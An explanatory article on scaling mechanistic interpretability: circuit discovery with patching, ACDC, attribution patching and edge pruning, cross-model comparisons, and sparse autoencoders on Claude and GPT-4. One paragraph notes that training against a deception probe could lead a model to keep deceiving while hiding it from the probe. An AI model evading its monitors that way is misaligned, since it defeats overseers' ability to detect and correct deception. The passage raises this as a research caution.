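# Scaling mechanistic interpretability to very large models, and training models to be interpretable

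## What a circuit is, and why size and training matter

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Researchers look for the parts that produce a given output, then alter them to see whether the output changes, whereas behavioural testing only scores a model's outputs on chosen inputs. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce one behaviour, along with the connections between them. Researchers first described circuits in image classifiers around 2020 and soon moved on to language models, but the best-understood circuits come from models that are tiny by today's standards. The methods are harder to apply to very large models, so some researchers have changed the training process to make models easier to analyse.

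### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Then, at each position, it outputs a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and converts the logits into probabilities.

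The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, with $h_{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$ and the normalisation steps left out:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

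Layers only add to a token's vector, so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added. An analyst can therefore ask how much any one part contributed to the output.

The $\mathrm{Attn}$ step consists of several attention heads working side by side, and these move information between positions. At position $t$ a head computes a query vector $q_t$. For position $t$ and each earlier position $s$ it also computes a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector $v_s$. The match between query and key sets a weight:

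$$A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights for each $t$ sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at position $t$. When researchers say that a head "attends to" a word, they mean that $A_{t,s}$ is large for that word's position $s$.

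The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each number output by $\sigma$ is the activation of one neuron.

The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and their counterparts in the attention heads, are weights. Training sets their values, which then stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each prompt, such as the residual stream, the attention pattern and the neuron values. A model's "size" is roughly the number of weights it has.

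Training adjusts the weights in many small steps so as to lower a quantity called the loss. For a model that predicts the next token, the loss over a text of $T$ predictions is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

so the loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that really came next. Nothing in the formula refers to how the model arrives at its prediction. Two sets of weights with equal loss count as equally good, even if a person could follow the workings of one and make no sense of the other.

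### Features and superposition

Early work studied neurons one at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so no one label fits it. This is called polysemanticity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that attention heads have the same problem. Many researchers have therefore moved to studying features. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that represents one concept. If a feature is a direction $\phi$, the projection $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly it is present in the activation $h$, and adding more of $\phi$ to $h$ should push the model's behaviour towards the concept.

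The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. This is possible because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere somewhat with one another, and each neuron overlaps with many features. Researchers now dispute the evidence that large language models work this way, partly because polysemantic neurons also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature. Much of the field still designs tools based on the hypothesis, including sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into features.

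A circuit can have either whole components or features as its nodes. The classic language-model circuits use components, mostly attention heads.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard way to test whether a component matters is to ablate it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and seeing what changes. The replacement may be zero, the component's average activation over many prompts, or its activation on some other prompt. The choice affects the result. For example, the activation may never be zero in normal use, and later layers may depend on its usual average.

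*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used ablation and related interventions to work out how GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters, does a simple grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name over the wrong one.

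A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found does something close to this with 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, with its earlier position.
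- Previous-token heads, of which there are two, copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, "went".
- Induction heads, also active at the second "John", find that copied information and so detect the repeat by another route. Together with the duplicate-token heads they number seven.
- Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) act at the final "to". They carry the signal there from the second "John" and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
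- Three name-mover heads attend to the names in the sentence, by now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output.
- Two negative name-mover heads do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging limits the loss when the model is wrong.
- Eight backup name-mover heads mostly leave the copying to others, and take it over when the regular name movers are missing.

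The backup heads were a surprise. Ablating all three name movers at once reduced the circuit's logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so favours redundant copies. If they are right, a training choice produced a third of the circuit's heads and made the circuit considerably more work to analyse.

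A team of five did the analysis. They traced the computation backwards from the output, one class of heads at a time, and ran separate experiments to establish what each class does. For the name movers, for example, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They ran out of time for some planned checks, and they did not study the MLP layers.

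To test the result, they ablated everything outside the circuit, replacing each outside head's activation with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name belongs in a certain place but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The circuit alone retained 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is good agreement, but the test sentences were built from the same 15 templates used to find the circuit.

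A small change to the sentence shows that the three-step recipe is incomplete. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names occur twice and crossing out repeated names leaves neither. GPT-2 small still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time. The circuit on its own did better than the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12, but this is an artifact of isolating it. Isolation cuts the paths by which the second "Mary" would reach the heads that detect repeats, so those heads detect only "John".

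It is also safer to speak of *a* circuit for a task than of *the* circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used automatic search on a token-copying task and found 75 circuits across five models. Within a model, the connections varied with how common the input tokens were, and even between repeated searches on the same kind of input, but the circuits were largely interchangeable in what they computed.

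### Four ways in which size matters

Wang and colleagues named larger models as a future challenge. Larger models pose several problems, and progress on one may not help with the others.

The number of parts grows fastest. Any component can use the output of any earlier component, so the number of possible connections increases roughly with the square of the number of components. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. Counting its connections in the same way, with separate ones for each head's queries, keys and values, gives about 40 million. Dividing the model into neurons or features gives many more.

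The tests also require more computation in a larger model. To test a connection, a researcher ablates it and runs the model again, usually on a whole set of prompts. The computation per run rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so one run of Chinchilla takes about 600 times as much as one run of GPT-2 small. Because Chinchilla also has more connections, testing all of them would take around 700,000 times as much. Researchers don't have to test every connection, though. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used the fact that the residual stream is additive to calculate every component's direct effect on Chinchilla's output from a single run per prompt. They then used interventions, which take more computation, only on the strongest candidates. It is harder to reduce the computation needed to test combinations of components,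 because each added component doubles the number of subsets. Even with 26 heads, Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of the subsets.

Explaining what the parts of a circuit do takes human effort, which a faster search doesn't reduce. Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions and found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right answer. Explaining what these components do was harder. One group of heads copies the letter of the correct option, and seems to identify it using a feature like "Nth item in a list". But when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random letters, that explanation only partly accounted for the heads' behaviour.

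Explanations of much smaller models can also be unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined an attention head in a 160-million-parameter model that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token head". In 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Newer tools also still require human labour. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation.

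Finally, a larger model does more things that need explaining. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family as Chinchilla scores 26% on a multiple-choice exam when it must answer with a letter, where guessing would give 25%. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla scores 68%, so only the larger model shows the ability that Lieberum and colleagues set out to explain. Researchers have fully explained what a few very small networks do on the data they were trained for, but Conmy and colleagues called this intractable for language models, so the field studies one task at a time. Most methods also explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, while much of what people want to understand in a large model happens over long stretches of text.

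The tasks that researchers have picked are probably not typical. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the GPT-2 study, chose behaviours that it expected to be easy to analyse. Buck Shlegeris, one of the study's authors, called such work "streetlight interpretability" in a 2022 recruitment announcement. A first look at how a model decides between "is" and "was" had turned up a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that this was closer to what language models mostly do. If he is right, the rest of a model's behaviour will be harder to explain than the neat circuits in the literature suggest.

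### Better tools, or different training

One response is to improve the tools for analysing finished models, with searches that need less compute, clearer units than neurons, and AI systems that do some of the explaining. The other is to train models that are easier to analyse. Sharkey and colleagues trace this second idea back to decision trees and linear models, which people could read directly. In transformers, it involves discouraging superposition. An ordinary architecture lets training pack features together in whatever way lowers the loss, but a developer can force most weights to zero, limit how many neurons are active at once, or build the network out of different units. Any of these may reduce performance somewhat, and none of them helps with models that already exist.

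Training a model to be readable is different from using readings of its internals to change how it behaves. A developer might penalize the number of active neurons so that the model gives much the same answers through computation a person can follow. To make the model deceive less, the developer might instead lower its reward whenever a probe detects deception. A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept from the model's activations. But the reward also improves if the model deceives as often as before and represents the deception in a form the probe misses.

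## Finding circuits by intervening on a model's own components

To find a circuit in a trained model, researchers change one component's activation and measure how much the output changes. Researchers ran these tests by hand to find the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. They have since automated the search and reduced the computation it needs enough to run it on models with billions of parameters. They have had less success explaining the components the search finds, and an explanation that fits one model may not fit another.

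### Activation patching

The basic experiment uses two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, takes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which should be high on the clean prompt and low on the corrupted one. The steps are:

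1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one activation with the stored clean value.
3. Let the rest of the run continue as normal, and record how far the metric moves towards its clean value.
4. Repeat for every activation of interest.

Nanda patched GPT-2 small's residual stream at each layer and position. In the early layers, only a patch at the giver's name, the one word that differs between the prompts, restored the answer "Mary". After a transition around layers 7 and 8, only a patch at the final word did. The information about who is giving therefore moves from the giver's name to the final word in those layers, which contain the S-inhibition heads.

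The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can show. Both prompts here call for a name, so the parts of the model that detect this do the same thing in both runs, and patching them changes nothing. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, note that researchers use many variants of the method, with little agreement on how to corrupt the prompt or which metric to use.

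Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching in Nanda's direction tests whether an activation is enough to restore the right answer, while the reverse tests whether the activation is necessary for it. Backup components like those in GPT-2 small can make the results of the second test misleading.

Researchers can also patch a single connection, or edge, between two components. A component's input is the sum of the outputs of everything before it. To patch the edge from $u$ to $v$, they replace $u$'s term in $v$'s sum and leave $u$'s term in every other component's sum unchanged.

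### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It treats the model as a graph $G$ whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head. A working copy $H$ begins with all the edges of $G$. ACDC moves through the nodes from the output back towards the input and, for each edge $w \to v$ into the current node, checks whether

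$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph, averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the predictions are identical. To remove an edge, ACDC replaces its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. If this raises the divergence by less than the threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves the edge out permanently, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

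One test of ACDC used a task that earlier researchers had analysed by hand, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit those researchers had found, and they covered all five of its component types.

ACDC did less well on the indirect-object task. With logit difference as the metric, it missed the negative name-mover heads, because those heads lower the score and removing them does no apparent harm. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Results also varied with the metric and the type of ablation, and in one experiment with the order in which ACDC visited the edges. Conmy and colleagues add that the hand-made circuits are an unreliable standard for comparison, since the people who made them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed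 important ones.

### Attribution patching

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with one calculation. Let $x$ be the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted prompt, $a_n(x)$ the activation of component $n$, and $m$ the metric. The exact effect of patching $n$ is

$$I(n) = m\big(x \mid a_n \leftarrow a_n(x')\big) - m(x)$$

If the patch makes only a small change, the metric is close to a straight-line function of the activation, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

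$$I(n) \approx \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_n}\right|_{x}$$

The first factor is the change in the activation, which is measured with one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) on each prompt. The second is the gradient, or how much the metric changes per small change in each number in the activation. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to get gradients, computes it for every component at once. Scoring all the model's components on one pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

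Nanda found the approximation decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream, where the patch is no longer a small change. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses that slower methods can check.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored edges in the same way, which they call edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes $v$'s input by the difference between $u$'s corrupted output $z'_u$ and its clean output $z_u$, so the score is

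$$(z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

EAP identified known circuits better and much faster than ACDC, even though it only approximates the tests that ACDC runs. Syed and colleagues still advise running ACDC afterwards on the edges that EAP keeps.

### The cost in numbers

The number of edges follows from the layout of the model. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, and layers numbered from 0, a head in layer $\ell$ can read from $1 + \ell(H+1)$ earlier nodes: the input embedding, plus $H$ heads and one MLP for each earlier layer. Each head has three inputs. The MLP has one, and also reads from the $H$ heads in its own layer. The output reads from everything. The total is

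$$E = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\Big[(3H+1)\big(1+\ell(H+1)\big) + H\Big] + 1 + L(H+1)$$

For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives 32,491 edges, which matches the figure in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so attribution patching, which uses two forward passes and one backward pass, takes about as much as four forward passes.

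| | GPT-2 small | 80 layers of 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 32,491 | 39,667,961 |
| Forward passes to patch every edge once | 32,491 | 39,667,961 |
| Attribution patching, in forward passes | about 4 | about 4 |
| Ratio | about 8,000 | about 10 million |

If one pass of the larger model took a second, patching every edge on a single pair of prompts would take 459 days, while attribution patching would take a few seconds plus the time to multiply out the scores. A careful researcher would then check the most promising edges by actually patching them, which would add about 17 minutes for the top 1,000.

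Smaller units make exhaustive patching even less practical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt, one per neuron per token position.

### When the gradient misleads

Attribution patching fails when the gradient at the clean prompt poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Attention is the main cause. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word, the softmax is saturated, so a small change to a query or key has almost no effect, even though a large change could still send the attention elsewhere.

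For example, if only one key varies, the attention weight on its word follows the curve $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the score for that word relative to the others. If $s$ falls from 8 on the clean prompt to 0 on the corrupted one, the weight drops from 0.9997 to 0.5. But the slope at $s=8$ is only about 0.0003, so the linear estimate is a drop of less than 0.003. A search based on this estimate would probably discard a key that determines where the head attends.

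Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ for the clean one and $e'$ for the corrupted one, in $K$ steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial\, m\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{K}(e-e')\big)}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}$$

At some point on the path, the softmax leaves its flat region and the gradient reflects the effect. Five steps were enough in practice. Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric, which plain EAP can't do because the divergence between the model and itself on the clean prompt is zero, and so is its gradient.

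Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a fully corrupted model scores 0. On the task of naming a capital city's country, EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On the indirect-object task, measured by logit difference, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, whereas circuits built from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

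Kramár and colleagues took a more targeted approach in their method, AtP\*. For each query or key, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for what comes after it. The score for a query is the change in each attention weight $A_k$ times the gradient for that weight:

$$\sum_k \big(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_k}$$

Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

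AtP\* also deals with cancellation. A component may push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one of them can make the estimated total far too small. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. An 80-layer model needs 80 backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. This takes noticeably more compute than plain attribution patching, but far less than millions of forward passes.

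Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less computation than any alternative they tried, and the attention fix improved it further. They use the scores as a filter and then actually patch the top-scoring components. This exposes false positives but not components that the filter missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

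Both remedies still need well-matched prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both require a corrupted prompt aligned with the clean one. Such a prompt is easy to make for sentences built from a template, but much harder for a long passage of ordinary text, which has no obvious counterpart that differs in just one detail.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC makes its decisions one edge at a time, and EAP scores each edge as if all the others were intact. Edge Pruning chooses the edges jointly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge from node $j$ to node $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Node $i$ then computes

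$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j<i}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is node $j$'s output in the current run and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 corrupts it. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to lower the KL divergence from the full model, with an added term that pushes towards a target number of removed edges. At the end, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

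Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a varied version of the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges, and each run used one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time, 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | not run |
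| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing at random between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's circuit did better than chance at this size. EAP came last here, although it beat ACDC in Syed and colleagues' comparison. Syed and colleagues checked whether a method picked the same edges as human analysts, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether the circuit reproduced the model's output.

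The largest model they searched was CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter programming model with 3,872,820 edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". When the prompt gave an instruction, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism in both cases.

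This search took 32 H100 processors. Edge Pruning needs a lot of memory because every node receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, so the program has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of as one running sum. The resulting circuit has a thousand edges, which is a tiny fraction of the model but still a lot for a person to understand. Bhaskar and colleagues inspected a small part of it by hand and left a full explanation to future work.

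### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2023 with the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They chose six exam subjects that the model was good at and looked for the components that raise the score of the correct letter. To calculate a component's direct effect, they normalised its output, multiplied it by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and subtracted the average over the four letters. They averaged this effect over 128 questions to pick out 45 key components.

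Patching confirmed that the set matters. When the researchers copied all 45 activations from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question. The heads fell into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right option and copy it.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
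- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
- "Amplification" heads come late in the model and seem to strengthen an answer that is already present.

One head in layer 24 had a total effect much larger than its direct effect. It attends to the text of the correct option and carries information from it to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use that information in their queries. The researchers call heads of this type content gatherers, and they connect identifying the correct answer to producing its letter.

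They then tested how far the "Nth item in a list" explanation of the correct letter heads holds. They could compress the queries and keys into three dimensions with no loss of performance, and in that space the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. With random letters as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

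Lieberum and colleagues did not investigate how Chinchilla determines which option is true, and they treated each MLP layer as a single block. Several links in their proposed circuit are hypotheses. They also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

Chinchilla is still unusually large for this kind of analysis. The 2026 cross-model comparisons used models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. Anthropic's 2025 circuit work on its Claude models used features in a substitute model instead of heads and MLP layers.

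### Whether circuits carry over to other models

If large models used the same circuits as small ones, researchers could study a small model and skip most of this work. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides some support for this idea. It tracked circuits in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. The algorithms and types of component tended to recur across sizes, although the particular heads could change during training, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

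The similarity weakens between model families. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examined how models with 1.7 billion to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Models in Alibaba's Qwen family had very consistent circuits across sizes, but other families did the task in qualitatively different ways.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the type of attention matters more than model size. In standard multi-head attention, which the Pythia models use, every head has its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh ablated heads in three models from each family, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to performance on a task.

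| Model | Indirect object | Copying a repeated pattern | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses facts that all models in a family recalled correctly. On these numbers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is easier to analyse than a Pythia model a fifth its size. Many recent large models share keys and values in this way, so Venkatesh suggests they may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

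However, the evidence that attention type is the cause is weak. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could settle the question. The count also favours Qwen, because disabling one shared set of keys and values in the Qwen models affects six or seven query heads, whereas disabling one Pythia head affects only that head. The Pythia figures also depend heavily on the choice of facts. The count fell from 93 to 4 on the full set of facts that Pythia-6.9B knew.

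*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares three models with about 1 billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense models. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks and so uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. For each task, Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, replaced their outputs with an average, and compared the change in accuracy with the change from doing the same to ten random sets of heads in the same layers. The table shows the group of heads with the strongest effect and the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points.

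| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | heads attending to the start year, −69 | heads attending to the start year, −1, though the logit margin shrinks | previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next item in a series | "successor" heads, −38 | "successor" heads, −81 | previous-token heads, −58 |
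| Who lives in which city | heads attending to the right city, +37 | previous-token heads, −32 | previous-token heads, −38 |

On the indirect-object task, all three models contain heads that look like the name movers of GPT-2 small. Ablating them hurts OLMoE's performance but raises Pythia's accuracy by 7 points. The Pythia heads in the bottom row attend to the right city, yet the model also does better without them (+37). A head's attention pattern is therefore not enough to establish its role. After Xu filtered out heads that mainly attend to the first token, ablating the remaining candidates lowered accuracy by 16 points.

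Xu stresses that no two of the twelve results share both the same leading group and the same size of effect. That is a strict standard, and previous-token heads lead in five of the twelve, including three of OLMoE's four tasks. Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models in general build on these heads, but the evidence so far comes from one such model.

The random controls are also relevant to Venkatesh's result. OLMo's "successor" heads are all in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer caused an average drop of 57.5 points, so most of the 81-point drop depends little on which heads Xu chose. In the two larger Qwen models, the single critical head for both names and facts is also in the first layer, and it may do general input processing that every task needs. Venkatesh's control for the name task can't rule this out, because it was a random head from a middle layer.

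Xu's results also call for caution because he reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of indirect-object sentences, whereas the team that found the original circuit measured 99.3% on sentences with very similar wording. Unless the difference in prompts explains this gap, Xu may have made a mistake in running that model. Even so, his ablations and the number-comparison study suggest that an explanation from one model family is at best a guide to which heads to test first in another.

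## Finding circuits through a sparse replacement model

Searching over heads and MLP layers shows where a model does something, but one component may do many unrelated things, so the circuit still needs explaining. Another approach is to train a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as features a person can label, then trace circuits from feature to feature. On some prompts this has produced readable explanations of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the second network takes a lot of compute to train, and the circuits describe an imperfect copy of the model.

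### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into feature activations $f_i(x)$, and its decoder turns these back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\big), \qquad \hat x = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$$

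ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the number of features $F$ is much larger than the length of $x$. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given token. Without the factor $\|w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i\|$, the SAE could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector long. The loss includes no term for meaning, so researchers label a feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it.

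Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in images, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features in the larger SAEs never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. These dead features made up 2% of the smallest SAE and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working features.

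In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained SAEs with fewer dead features. They replaced the activity penalty, which shrinks all feature activations towards zero, with a rule that keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token. They also initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to predict whatever the live ones miss. Their largest SAE had 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4, and only 7% were dead.

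Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the improvement seems to have a limit. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance with $n$ features, $k$ of them active, as

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The second term doesn't depend on $n$. For $k=32$ it is about 0.20, so on this fit about a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however large the dictionary became. Some of that variance may be noise, or structure that a sum of sparse features can't capture. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

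Even a modest reconstruction error can make a model much worse at prediction. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at that one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from their 16-million-feature SAE, the prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing a whole layer of the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores high on this measure.

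### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

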